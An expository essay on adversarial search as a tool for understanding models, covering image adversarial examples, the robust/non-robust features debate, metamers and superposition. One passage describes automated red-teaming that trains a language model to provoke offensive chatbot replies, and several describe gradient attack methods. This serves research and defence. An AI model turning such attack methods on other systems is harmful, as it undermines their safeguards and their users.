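# Adversarial search as a way of understanding models

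## What adversarial search is and what a found input can show

A machine-learning model is a function that takes an input, such as an image or a piece of text, and returns an output, such as a label or a reply. Training sets the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine which output it gives for each input. The people who built a model usually cannot tell from its weights what it will do with an input they have not tried. Adversarial search is one way to find out. The term covers any procedure that optimises or samples over inputs to find ones that produce a chosen output or behaviour. For example, it might find a photograph that an image classifier mislabels, or a question that makes a chatbot reply with an insult.

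Researchers mostly use adversarial search for security, to find and fix weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. The inputs they find are also evidence about the model, though people have disagreed on how good that evidence is. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, recommended attacks as a tool of analysis, because a string that derails a model on almost any input points to some general pattern in the model's behaviour. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, were more sceptical. They wrote that earlier adversarial inputs mostly looked arbitrary or unintelligible, citing a string from Wallace's group as one example, and that earlier work had not examined whether such inputs shed light on where and why language models misbehave.

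### The search problem

Nearly all of these searches are versions of one problem. Write f for the target model (the model under study), S for the set of inputs that the search may use, and B for a score that measures how strongly an output shows the behaviour of interest. The task is then to

find x in S that maximises B(f(x)).

In the classic set-up, S contains every image that differs from one given photograph by at most ε, the perturbation budget. Any input the search finds will look like that photograph, and it is evidence about how the model behaves on images very close to it. Wallace and colleagues instead looked for one short string to put in front of every text in a dataset. They averaged the score over the dataset, so a string that happened to work on a single text was not enough. Perez and colleagues restricted S to well-formed questions because they wanted failures that a user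 might run into. This restriction excludes gibberish strings, even effective ones.

The score must be chosen just as carefully. For a classifier, B can be the probability of the wrong label. A language model doesn't output a probability that its reply is offensive, so Perez and colleagues trained a second model to judge the replies. A search that maximises a judge's score will also find replies that the judge wrongly scores highly. Perez and colleagues therefore advised that when the judge is flawed, other classifiers or people should check what the search finds.

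Researchers can search for these inputs in several ways. With access to the weights, they can compute the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to raise B fastest. Words can't be changed in tiny steps as pixels can, so Wallace and colleagues start from a dummy string such as "the the the", use the gradient to estimate which swaps from the vocabulary would help most, try the best candidates and repeat. Researchers can also search through a generator, a separate network that produces images. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes attacks that adjust the generator's internal values instead of the pixels, so the result stays within what the generator can produce. A language model can also write candidate prompts without access to the target's weights.

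No method covers all of S, so a search that finds nothing proves little. Perez and colleagues take such a result only as evidence of low risk on the distribution of cases they tried.

### Adversarial examples, universal perturbations and red-teaming

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For an image x and a wrong label l, they searched for the smallest change r such that the network's output f(x + r) was l. On photographs, the change was often too small to see. They described the resulting inputs as low-probability pockets that lie close to ordinary images but that random sampling around those images would almost never find. Networks with a different architecture or different training data often misclassified the same altered images.

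A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation that needs only a weighted sum. Suppose a model multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. Shift every pixel by ε, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. If the weights have average size m, the sum grows by ε·m·n. The shift to any one pixel stays tiny, but n for a small colour photograph is around 150,000, so the total can be large. Random noise of the same size does little, since its pushes up and down cancel on average. Neural networks are not plain weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues guessed that they behave enough like them for one gradient step to work:

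change = ε · sign(gradient of the training loss with respect to the input).

The "fast gradient sign method" changes each pixel of an image by a fixed amount, ε, in the direction that increases the network's error. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and ε set to 0.25, it made one network misread 89.4% of a standard set of handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" compares such classifiers to a Potemkin village, a façade that holds up on naturally occurring data but fails on unusual inputs.

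Each of those perturbations was computed for one image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single vector v, below a fixed size, that changes the label of most images. Their algorithm goes through a set of images one at a time. Whenever the current v fails to change an image's label, the algorithm adds the smallest change to v that would do so, then shrinks v back to the permitted size. With a limit of 10 on pixel values that run to about 250, one v per network changed the labels of 78% to 94% of images not used to compute it. Most images ended up in a few "dominant" classes, which the authors suspect occupy large regions of the space of images. This is a finding about the whole classifier that no single adversarial example could provide. Shuffling the images before running the algorithm produced quite different vectors that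 also worked.

Red-teaming means trying to make a system misbehave before its users do. People used to write the test cases by hand, which is slow and leaves gaps. Perez and colleagues automated it with three models: a "red" language model writes questions, the target replies, and a classifier flags harmful replies. Their target was a chatbot with 280 billion weights. They sampled half a million questions from the red model with a one-line prompt, and 18,444 of them (3.7%) drew offensive replies. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the red model for questions that drew such replies, and the rate rose above 40%. By then 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", for example asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible.

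### Attribution, probes and sparse autoencoders

Adversarial search is one of several ways to study a model, and they answer different questions. Attribution scores each part of a given input by its contribution to the output, for example by marking the pixels that led to a label. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) define attribution relative to a baseline, an input that represents the absence of any signal, such as a black image, because people assign blame by comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Scores based only on the gradient at the input can be badly wrong. If a function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, its gradient at x = 2 is zero, so x gets no credit even though it is responsible for the entire change from the baseline at 0. Their method, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients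 along the straight line from the baseline to the input, and the scores then sum exactly to the difference between the two outputs.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property from a neural network's activations, the numbers that each layer produces for a given input. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced linear probes. In an example from Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a model judges whether a text is positive or negative, and the probe tries to identify each word's part of speech from one layer's activations. If the probe succeeds, that shows the layer's activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

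To use a probe, a researcher must first choose a property and collect labelled examples. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second network, trained to rewrite each set of activations as a combination of a few directions from a very large learned set. Researchers then look at which inputs activate a direction and try to name it, often with a language model's help. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a broad survey of such methods, describes sparse autoencoders that extract millions of these directions from one model.

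Attribution shows which part of a given input mattered, and probes and sparse autoencoders show what can be read from the activations. Adversarial search looks for an input that would change the output. The difference matters most for inputs that nobody has thought of. Casper and colleagues point out that tools which work through a dataset can describe a model's behaviour only on features the dataset contains, whereas a search can build inputs the dataset lacks. But search provides evidence only about inputs and outputs, even when it uses the weights to guide the search. Barez and colleagues note that two models can behave identically and still compute their answers differently, one from robust features and the other from brittle shortcuts. If two models agree on every input, search cannot find one that distinguishes them.

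### Four claims that a found input might support

If the search succeeds, the input it finds shows only that the behaviour is possible. It doesn't show that the behaviour is common in ordinary use, that other models share it, or that the model relies on some feature a person could name. A feature is a function of the input whose value a model can use, and a model relies on a feature if changing that feature changes its output.

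An invented spam filter illustrates the gap. The filter adds up one weight per word and blocks any message that scores above zero. A certain scam scores 2.1. A search over three-word additions finds that appending "gravel ledger Tuesday" gets the scam through, because each word has a weight of −0.8 and the total falls to −0.3. This proves that the filter can let the scam pass. The filter depends on those exact words, each of which happened to appear in a handful of training messages that were all legitimate. It would be wrong to infer from "ledger" that accounting language in general lowers the score, since "invoice" has a weight of +0.4, and using it in place of "ledger" brings the score back up to 0.9. The phrase never appears in a million real emails, and a second filter, trained on different mail, gives the three words weights near zero and still blocks the scam.

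It can be hard to name the feature a found input exploits, even when nothing about the model is hidden. Goodfellow and colleagues took a simple classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s, for which they could write down the most damaging perturbation exactly. It raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%, yet they judged that a person would not readily connect the pattern with 3s or 7s. People can also see something familiar in a found input and wrongly credit it with the effect. Casper and colleagues warn that a synthetic image may work through what people see in it or through "hidden motifs" that they do not notice, and that further testing is needed to tell which. Some adversarial examples have no useful feature behind them. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace many adversarial examples to non-robust features, patterns that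 predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse. They acknowledge that others exploit no such pattern.

The red-teaming figures show most plainly that adversarial search does not measure how often a model fails in ordinary use. The same chatbot gave offensive replies to 3.7% of questions or to over 40%, depending on how strongly the red model had been trained to provoke it. Even the lower figure is based on conversation openers written by a language model, so estimating the rate for ordinary users would require a sample of ordinary use.

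Success rates vary too much to assume that an input found on one model will transfer to another. Szegedy and colleagues measured transfer rates from about 2% to 87% between pairs of models. The universal perturbations of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues changed between 39% and 74% of labels on networks other than the one they were computed on. Those rates are high for perturbations made without reference to the second network, but many images still kept their labels.

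### The opposite search: inputs that a model treats alike

All of these searches look for excessive sensitivity, where a model responds to changes that should not affect it. A model can also fail to respond to changes that should. Finding those failures requires the reverse procedure of holding the output or the activations fixed and looking for inputs that differ.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, compare two kinds of adversarial example. A perturbation-based example changes the model's label but not the true class, as judged by an oracle (in practice a person), and an invariance-based example does the reverse. To find invariance-based examples, they built an image classifier that can be run in reverse. Its last layer holds 1,000 numbers that determine the label, plus many others that the classification never uses. They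 combined the 1,000 numbers from one photograph with the remaining numbers from another, and ran the network in reverse to produce an image. The resulting images looked like the second photograph, but the classifier gave them exactly the same probabilities over all 1,000 classes as the first. The network was about as accurate as common ones of its time, and a gradient-based version of the attack also worked on a conventional network. They attribute this invariance to standard training, which rewards a classifier for finding enough evidence to get the label right but not for taking account of the rest.

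Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, ran a similar search at every stage of a network for model metamers, inputs that produce nearly the same activations at that stage as a natural image or sound. They started from white noise and adjusted it by gradient descent until the activations matched, keeping the result only if the match was far better than chance and the model's decision was the same as for the original. People then sorted the images into 16 categories. For all ten standard vision networks, they recognised metamers from early stages fairly well but could hardly recognise those from the latest stages, many of which looked like noise. Other models' success at recognising a metamer predicted people's success well, which suggests that much of what each model ignores is peculiar to that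 model and not required by the task. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports that reading, since late-stage images optimised against several networks in turn can look natural and be recognisable.

Here too the result depends on S and on the method. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that classifiers trained to resist small perturbations become more vulnerable to invariance-based examples. In the metamer experiments, according to the summary in *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025), training against adversarial perturbations did more than any other change to make metamers recognisable. These findings need not conflict, because the first concerns images within a small distance of a real one and the second concerns images generated from noise.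 *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) replaced gradient descent with a gradient-free search and found images much farther from the original than metamers are. For the late layers of standard networks, other networks also recognised these images far more often than metamers. The set of inputs that a network treats alike is evidently large, and each method samples a different part of it.

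## Image perturbations that carry information about the class

A perturbation that makes a network classify a cat as a deer usually looks like noise. It may exploit an accident of that network's weights, which another network trained on the same photographs would not share, or it may contain faint patterns that occur more often in photographs of deer. The distinction matters for understanding models because a pattern in the data probably affects every similar network trained on that data. Ilyas and colleagues, who trace many adversarial examples to such patterns, tested the idea by training new networks on images in which only the perturbation was meant to predict the label.

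### Useful, robust and non-robust features

The definitions assume two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. Each feature f gives an input x a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. Ilyas and colleagues call it ρ-useful if it agrees with the label on average:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, with ρ > 0,

where E is the average over the data. They call it γ-robustly useful if it still agrees after the worst change δ that the perturbation budget allows for each input:

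E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, with γ > 0.

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition, with ρ clearly above zero, but an adversary can drive its average agreement with the label below zero.

A small invented dataset shows how this can happen. Each input has 100 coordinates, all independent normal variables with mean 0.1y and standard deviation 1. One coordinate alone gives the right label only 54% of the time. The sum of all 100 has mean 10y and standard deviation 10, so its sign is right 84% of the time. If an adversary shifts every coordinate by −0.2y, a fifth of its standard deviation, the mean of the sum becomes 10y − 20y = −10y, and accuracy falls to 16%. Scaled to variance 1, the sum has a usefulness of 0.71 before the attack and −0.71 after it. Many tiny changes add up here as they do in the weighted sum that Goodfellow and colleagues described, but these weights are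 not a mistake, because anyone classifying the data from those 100 coordinates would add them up.

Suppose the inputs also have one strong coordinate, with mean 2y and standard deviation 1. A classifier that uses only this coordinate is 97.7% accurate, falling to 96.4% after a shift of 0.2 against the label. The best classifier for unperturbed data combines the strong coordinate with the 100 weak ones and reaches 98.7%, but the same attack cuts that to 88%. Standard training optimizes accuracy on unperturbed data, so it favours the combination. Adversarial training fits the network to the worst permitted perturbation of each input, which pushes it towards ignoring the weak coordinates.

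### Building the three datasets

Nobody can list the features of a photograph the way they can list coordinates, so Ilyas and colleagues used trained networks to manipulate the features. They worked with CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes, and a restricted version of ImageNet with nine broad classes such as dog, bird and insect.

Their robust dataset is meant to keep only the features that an adversarially trained network uses. For each training image x, they took another training image at random and changed its pixels by gradient descent until it produced nearly the same activations as x in the network's last layer before the output. They gave the new image the label of x. Since the starting image had nothing to do with that label, any feature the network ignored should be useless for predicting it. A new network trained normally on these images reached 85.4% accuracy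 on the original CIFAR-10 test set. Under attack with a budget of 0.25, it got 48.2% right, compared with 4.5% for a network trained normally on the original photographs and 82.5% for one trained adversarially. When they repeated the procedure with a standard network in place of the adversarially trained one, the new network got 87.7% right on clean images and 0.8% under attack. Both new networks were trained the same way, so the difference in robustness must have come from the images.

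The random-label dataset isolates the perturbations themselves:

1. Train a standard network on the original photographs.
2. For each photograph, pick a target class t at random.
3. Take 100 small gradient steps that make the network favour t, and keep the total change within the budget.
4. Store the altered photograph with the label t, and train a new network from scratch on the results.
5. Test the new network on the original test photographs with their correct labels.

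For CIFAR-10, the perturbation budget was 0.5, measured as the straight-line distance between images with pixel values from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over the image, this changes each pixel value by about 2 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. To a person, the training set looks like ordinary photographs with random labels, so nobody could learn to tell a cat from a deer by studying it.

The fixed-label dataset differs only in the choice of t, which is always the next class in the list. Every cat gets the label "deer", every deer the label "dog", and so on. This makes the test harder, because the visible content of each image now predicts the label perfectly, and a network that learns from that content will be wrong on the real test set. In the invented data, after an attack that shifts every coordinate by 0.2 towards the false label, the best classifier for the relabelled data relies mostly on the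 strong coordinate and gets only about 10% of the original inputs right. A network trained on the fixed-label dataset can therefore score well on the real test set only if the non-robust features are strong enough to compete with the visible content.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Fixed labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

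All these scores are far above chance, which is 10% on CIFAR-10. Scores on a separately collected set of test photographs were also well above chance, at 55% for the random-label network and 44% for the fixed-label network. The fixed-label CIFAR-10 network got only 16.2% when scored against the shifted labels it had been trained on, so it had learned more from the perturbations than from the visible content. As a control, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the fixed-label set with perturbations computed on an adversarially trained network. A network trained on this set scored 5.8% on the true labels and 65.5% on the shifted ones.

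The same idea would explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. If two networks learn the same non-robust features from the data, a perturbation that reverses those features should fool both. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-label set made from a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that had learned the most from this set. This is what we would expect if the networks shared features, though five architectures are a small sample.

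### Why training on wrong labels can work

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that the random-label result must occur in a simple case. They took a network with one hidden layer and training inputs x₁ to x_N that are nearly at right angles to one another, as high-dimensional data often are. After long training, such a network classifies a new input z by the sign of

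F(z) = Σ λₙ yₙ ⟨xₙ, z⟩,

where ⟨xₙ, z⟩ measures how far the two inputs point the same way and each λₙ is a positive weight. The gradient of F with respect to z is Σ λₙ yₙ xₙ, so the most effective perturbation towards a target label is a weighted sum of the training inputs themselves, with signs given by their true labels. It looks like noise because it is thousands of images on top of one another.

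A second network trained on the perturbed, mislabelled inputs then has a decision rule with two terms. One comes from the visible images with their wrong labels, and the other is a positive multiple of F(z), the first network's rule. With random labels, the contributions to the first term mostly cancel, and for a typical test input the F(z) term outgrows the first term by a factor of about the square root of N. The second network therefore agrees with the first except on inputs that closely resemble a few training images. The proof also covers perturbations added to random noise instead of natural images. A follow-up, *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations*, proves a similar result for any data distribution, provided the network is wide enough.

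The effect also appears in medical images. In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the random-label experiment on five medical datasets. Their new networks reached 59.2% accuracy on tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.6% on chest X-rays for pneumonia, where guessing gives 50%. They also compared normally and adversarially trained networks to measure how much performance depends on such features. Adversarial training cut accuracy on the tissue slides from 88.6% to 76.1%, but raised it from 24.9% to 45.8% on versions of the slides with blur, noise and altered contrast. All the datasets except the pneumonia X-rays showed this reversal. The corruptions were artificial, so images from a different hospital might give another result.

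### Objections to the experiments

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published comments on the work and replies to them. One concern was that robust features might leak into the random-label set. In the invented data, the strong coordinate is initially unrelated to the random label t, but the attack shifts it by 0.2t, which is enough for a new classifier to learn which way the coordinate points. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) measured the effect with a linear classifier that used only ten provably robust linear features. Trained on the random-label CIFAR-10 set, it scored 23.5% on the real test set. That is a lower bound on the leakage, and a substantial part of the 63.3% total. (Goh compares it with a total of 88%, which is the figure for restricted ImageNet.) The same classifier trained on the fixed-label set scored 6.8%, below chance, so he found no leakage there. Engstrom,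 Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that this concern was one of their main reasons for building the fixed-label set. The fixed-label result of 43.7% is therefore better evidence than the random-label result of 63.3%. Mouton and colleagues used only random labels, so some of their medical results may also come from leakage.

Goh's other comment, *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019), concerned the definition. He showed that the robust usefulness of a linear feature is its ordinary usefulness minus a penalty that grows with ε. Mixing a robust, useful feature with a fragile feature that predicts nothing can make the penalty large enough for the mixture to count as useful and non-robust, even though nothing predictive in it is fragile. Engstrom and colleagues accepted that their definition allows this, but pointed out that such mixtures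 could not produce the fixed-label result, because an attack would flip only the useless part and the new network would then learn the wrong class from the predictive part.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that perturbations without any useful features are also easy to find. He trained ten extra networks for the same task and searched for a perturbation that would make the target network answer t while the ten others continued to give the true label y. In symbols, the search minimised

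L(f, x + δ, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x + δ, y),

where L is the training loss, f the target and f₁ to f₁₀ the others. With a limit of 8/255 on the change to any pixel value, this fooled the target network on 98.6% of attempts, almost as often as the ordinary attack (99.6%). When Nakkiran tried the perturbations on a freshly trained network, the ordinary ones produced the chosen class 52.1% of the time and his own 0.8%. He then repeated the fixed-label experiment. Networks trained on ordinary perturbations scored 23.7% on the true labels, and those trained on his scored 2.5%.

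He also built a dataset with no fragile features. Each image is all black or all white with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple rule classifies the images correctly even under changes of 0.9 per pixel. A network he trained until it had memorised the wrong labels changed its answer on almost every test image after a change of 0.01, but one he stopped training early was robust.

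Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had not meant to say all adversarial examples come from useful features. They argued that Nakkiran's results strengthen the link between transfer and features, since new networks also learned nothing from perturbations made not to transfer. That seems right, and his dataset falls on the trend line from their transfer experiment. His replication weakens another claim, that networks rely more on non-robust features than on robust ones when the two conflict. With his ordinary perturbations, the new network scored 23.7% on the true labels and 40.4% on the shifted ones, reversing the order in the original experiment. With a budget of 2.5 in straight-line distance, the scores were 33.2% and 27.3%. Which features networks rely on more apparently depends on the budget and on how the perturbation is measured.

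Eric Wallace questioned whether the perturbations were needed. For *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019), he trained a network briefly, to 63.1% test accuracy, and collected the 18,768 training photographs that it misclassified. He then trained a new network on only these photographs, unaltered, using the first network's wrong labels. The new network scored 49.7% on the real test set. Wallace concluded that a trained network's errors reveal what it has learned, and that a new network can recover part of it from them. Engstrom and colleagues replied that this restates their own hypothesis. A network that mistakes a horse on grass for a frog may have learned to associate green backgrounds with frogs, which is useful on real photographs, and the new network learns the same association from the error. Labels that agree with the first network are not enough, because Nakkiran's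 perturbed images also have such labels and training on them fails. The labels must also reflect patterns that help on new images.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, objected that all this evidence comes from one kind of learning, predicting labels. They built robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 by matching activations, as in the original work, and trained networks on them with three methods that use no labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to recognise two altered copies of an image as the same, masked-image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion trains it to remove noise. They then fitted a linear classifier to each network's activations and divided its accuracy by the accuracy after training on the original photographs. Across the four kinds of learning, including ordinary classification, the lowest ratio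 was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. Adversarial examples transferred well between architectures trained on labels, but poorly between kinds of learning, even with the same architecture. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one kind of learning.

These results narrow the original claim but do not overturn it. Training without labels does little to make a model represent a faint pattern that is notable mainly for predicting the label. The pattern is no less predictive if such a model does not represent it, and a classifier trained on labels can still rely on it. But the results rule out the idea that a perturbation reveals something about deer that any good model of images would need to represent.

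### Separating data features from the quirks of one network

By 2019 researchers knew that both sorts of adversarial example exist, but not how common each is in an ordinary search. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) proposed a way to measure this. Networks that start from different random weights but otherwise train in the same way tend to learn similar boundaries between classes. A perturbation that changes a feature of the data should therefore change the answers of these other networks too, while one that exploits a quirk of the target network should hardly affect them.

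Crawford and colleagues trained four sister networks for each target and averaged their output probabilities. For every successful adversarial example they measured how far this average moved between the original image and the altered one, using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. A raw distance is hard to interpret, because confident networks produce larger ones, so they divided it by a natural yardstick:

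score = (distance between the sisters' outputs for the original and altered image) / (average distance between their outputs for clean images of the two classes).

When an image of a cat is altered so that the target classifies it as a deer, a score of 1 means the sisters' output moved as far as it does between a real cat and a real deer. A score near 0 means the perturbation worked only on the target. Crawford and colleagues call these low-scoring examples "adversarial bugs" and report how many fall below 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10.

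The share of quirks depends heavily on the perturbation budget, which is the largest change allowed to any pixel value. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for a ResNet-50. The last column is for a network trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights that can be changed slightly without doing much harm.

| Budget | Accuracy under attack, normal training | Scores below 0.10, normal training | Scores below 0.10, sharpness-aware training |
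|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 3.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

At 1/255 most attacks fail and nearly two thirds of those that succeed exploit quirks, whereas at 8/255 almost every attack succeeds and almost none exploits one. The trend was the same for photographs of house numbers, with 34.7% below the cut-off at 3/255 and 1.2% at 16/255. For an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the change required much larger perturbations, with 36.6% below the cut-off at 8/255 and 3.5% at 32/255.

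Crawford and colleagues infer that a quirk often needs a smaller change than a data feature, and that gradient searches tend to find data features once the budget allows, because those features shaped the network most during training. Nakkiran searched for non-transferring perturbations at 8/255 and found one for nearly every image, so the 0.2% does not mean that quirks disappear at that budget. The percentages describe what an ordinary gradient search tends to return, and a different search on the same network could return a very different mixture.

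Two further tests support the score. Crawford and colleagues had trained their networks with random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes, which encourages a network to use features that survive such changes. They applied the same changes to adversarial examples made with a budget of 16/255. Of the ordinary examples, 95.1% kept their target label. Of the examples made with Nakkiran's method, which is designed to prevent transfer, 3.9% kept the target label and 85.7% went back to the source image's label.

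They also repeated the retraining experiments. A new network trained on ordinary perturbations with random labels classified 62.0% of the real test images correctly, close to the original 63.3%, while one trained on non-transferring perturbations managed 11.3%, about chance. With fixed labels the figures were 33.4% and 7.8%. So perturbations that don't affect the sister networks also don't teach a new network to classify real images. This is the best reason to trust the score, because the new network is tested on images that played no part in making the perturbations.

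Sharpness-aware training results suggest that quirks and easily altered data features have different causes. The method more than halved the share of quirks at the smaller budgets. But the average change needed to alter a data feature, measured by Euclidean distance, was 0.38, the same as after normal training, whereas adversarial training raised it to 1.61. Quirks seem to sit in narrow dips in the loss that a small random change to the image is enough to escape.

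The score also changes the interpretation of the robust dataset. In Crawford and colleagues' replication, a network trained on that dataset kept only 2.0% accuracy at 8/255, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained network used to make the dataset. Li and colleagues had also found little robustness after such training, and took this as evidence that the data are not the only source of the weakness. That explanation implies that most of the remaining attacks should be quirks, but only 9.6% had the low scores (below 0.10) that indicate quirks. Crawford and colleagues conclude that the supposedly robust images still contain non-robust features, which a network learns again when trained on those images in the ordinary way.

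Crawford and colleagues expect most real perturbations to mix the two kinds, so any cut-off on the score is a convention. They also warn that the method may fail where repeated training runs give very different networks. The sister networks share the target's architecture and training images, so a fault common to all five, such as a response to the same mislabelled photographs, would count as a feature of the data.

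### What a perturbation shows about reliance

If a perturbation changes a network's answer, the network relies on something that the perturbation changed. The experiments show that we can learn little about what that is from one network. Many searches, including the original one by Szegedy and colleagues, look for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer. According to Crawford and colleagues' figures, these searches are the most likely to find a quirk of that network.

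Before making a wider claim, a researcher can test the perturbation on retrained copies of the network. If it changes their classifications too, the finding concerns the data and this way of training on them. If it doesn't, the finding concerns one set of weights, which may still matter a great deal to whoever is using that network but gives no reason to expect the same behaviour after the next training run. Testing on a single other network gives weaker evidence either way, since Nakkiran's ordinary perturbations produced the chosen class on a fresh network only about half the time.

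Even a perturbation that passes this check does not show how much the network relies on the feature when it classifies ordinary photographs. The 43.7% measures what a new network can learn from perturbations alone, not how much of the first network's accuracy depends on them. Comparisons with adversarially trained networks come closer to measuring that dependence, and in the medical images the difference was between 2 and 12 percentage points. These comparisons are also imperfect, because adversarial training may change more than the network's use of fragile features.

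Transfer also doesn't let researchers name the feature. Kumano and colleagues could write an exact formula for their perturbation, but it was a sum over the whole training set. To get a result they can name, researchers have to restrict the search, for example to image patches that a person can describe. The retraining experiments don't show how a network stores these features, including whether they share neurons with other features (superposition).

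Attribution does not avoid the problem. Mouton and colleagues compared attribution maps for a kidney scan before and after a small perturbation. The pixels highlighted for an adversarially trained network stayed on the relevant anatomy, while those for a standard network looked like scattered noise and changed markedly with the perturbation. If the standard network relies on non-robust features, its noisy map may be roughly correct rather than a fault of the attribution method. Ilyas and colleagues argue that techniques which make such maps look cleaner can hide features the network uses, and that a faithful explanation people can understand may require training the network differently.

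## Perturbations and features that share the same neurons

The retraining experiments show that many perturbations contain patterns a new network can learn from, but they don't explain why such small changes affect the original network so much. One explanation is that a layer represents more features than it has neurons, so features share neurons. Changing one feature then slightly changes how strongly the network detects others, and an attacker can combine many of these small effects into a large one. If so, perturbations reveal how a network stores features as well as which features are in the data.

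Others had speculated that networks store more features than they have dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in networks small enough to inspect completely, and called it superposition. In these networks, each feature has a direction in the space of a layer's activations, and the activations are the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's value. A later layer reads a feature by measuring how far the activations point along its direction. A layer with n neurons has room for only n directions at right angles to one another. When there are more features than neurons, some directions overlap, and reading one feature picks up part of the others, which is called interference.

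Two features can share neurons without interfering with each other. For example, features stored along (1, 1) and (1, −1) both use both neurons, but their directions are at right angles, so a later layer can recover each one exactly. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, therefore define superposition by overlapping directions rather than by neurons that respond to several things.

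### Five features in two dimensions

In one of the 2022 models, a network had to store five features in two dimensions. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, training arranged them as a pentagon. Suppose the five directions have length 1 and lie 72 degrees apart. Neighbours then overlap by cos 72° = 0.309, and features two steps apart by cos 144° = −0.809. The reading of feature 1 is

x₁ + 0.309(x₂ + x₅) − 0.809(x₃ + x₄).

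If only feature 2 is present, with value 1, feature 1 reads 0.309 when it should read 0. The network can fix this by subtracting 0.309 from every reading and setting negative results to zero. That removes all the false readings, though it also shrinks the true one to 0.691. The fix works as long as features rarely occur together, which is why superposition suits sparse features.

An attacker can change all five features at once. If each may change by at most ε, the best choice is to raise features 1, 2 and 5 and lower 3 and 4. The reading of feature 1 then moves by

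ε(1 + 2 × 0.309 + 2 × 0.809) = 3.236ε,

compared with ε if every feature had its own dimension. With feature 2 present and ε = 0.1, the network's output for feature 1 rises from 0 to 0.32. Less than a third of that comes from the change to feature 1 itself. If the budget instead limits the straight-line size of the whole change, the factor is 1.58, the square root of the 2.5 features per dimension.

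Features 2 to 5 may have nothing to do with feature 1, whereas the 100 weak coordinates in the earlier invented dataset all helped to predict the label. These features affect the reading of feature 1 only because of where the network stores them. Elhage and colleagues point out that more data would not necessarily remove this interference, because superposition can be the best solution even with unlimited sparse data.

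### Controlling overlap in toy models

Elhage and colleagues attacked their models with perturbations a tenth the size of an average input. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and closely tracked the number of features per dimension. They were reluctant to extend this to real networks, but said a "superposition maximalist" would predict that robust networks should perform worse and be easier to interpret, and that attacks might transfer. In a brief test, adversarial training reduced superposition, but eliminating it took attacks 80% as large as the input.

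In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue that superposition is a major cause of adversarial examples and may be the main one. They argue on theoretical grounds that superposition could account for six known phenomena, including the noise-like look of perturbations and the success of training on perturbed, mislabelled images. They also support their claim with three experiments, two on toy models and one on an image classifier.

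Gorton and Lewis used toy models that stored 100 features in 20 dimensions and had to reproduce the input. In the first experiment, they trained 30 models on data of different sparsity. Sparser features led to more superposition and greater vulnerability, and the two had a correlation of about 0.99 under the attack used by Elhage and colleagues. Vulnerability dipped where the features formed opposite pairs, perhaps because each feature then overlaps with only one other. Changing the sparsity also changes the data used to compare the models, but Gorton and Lewis argue that this should hide the effect rather than create it.

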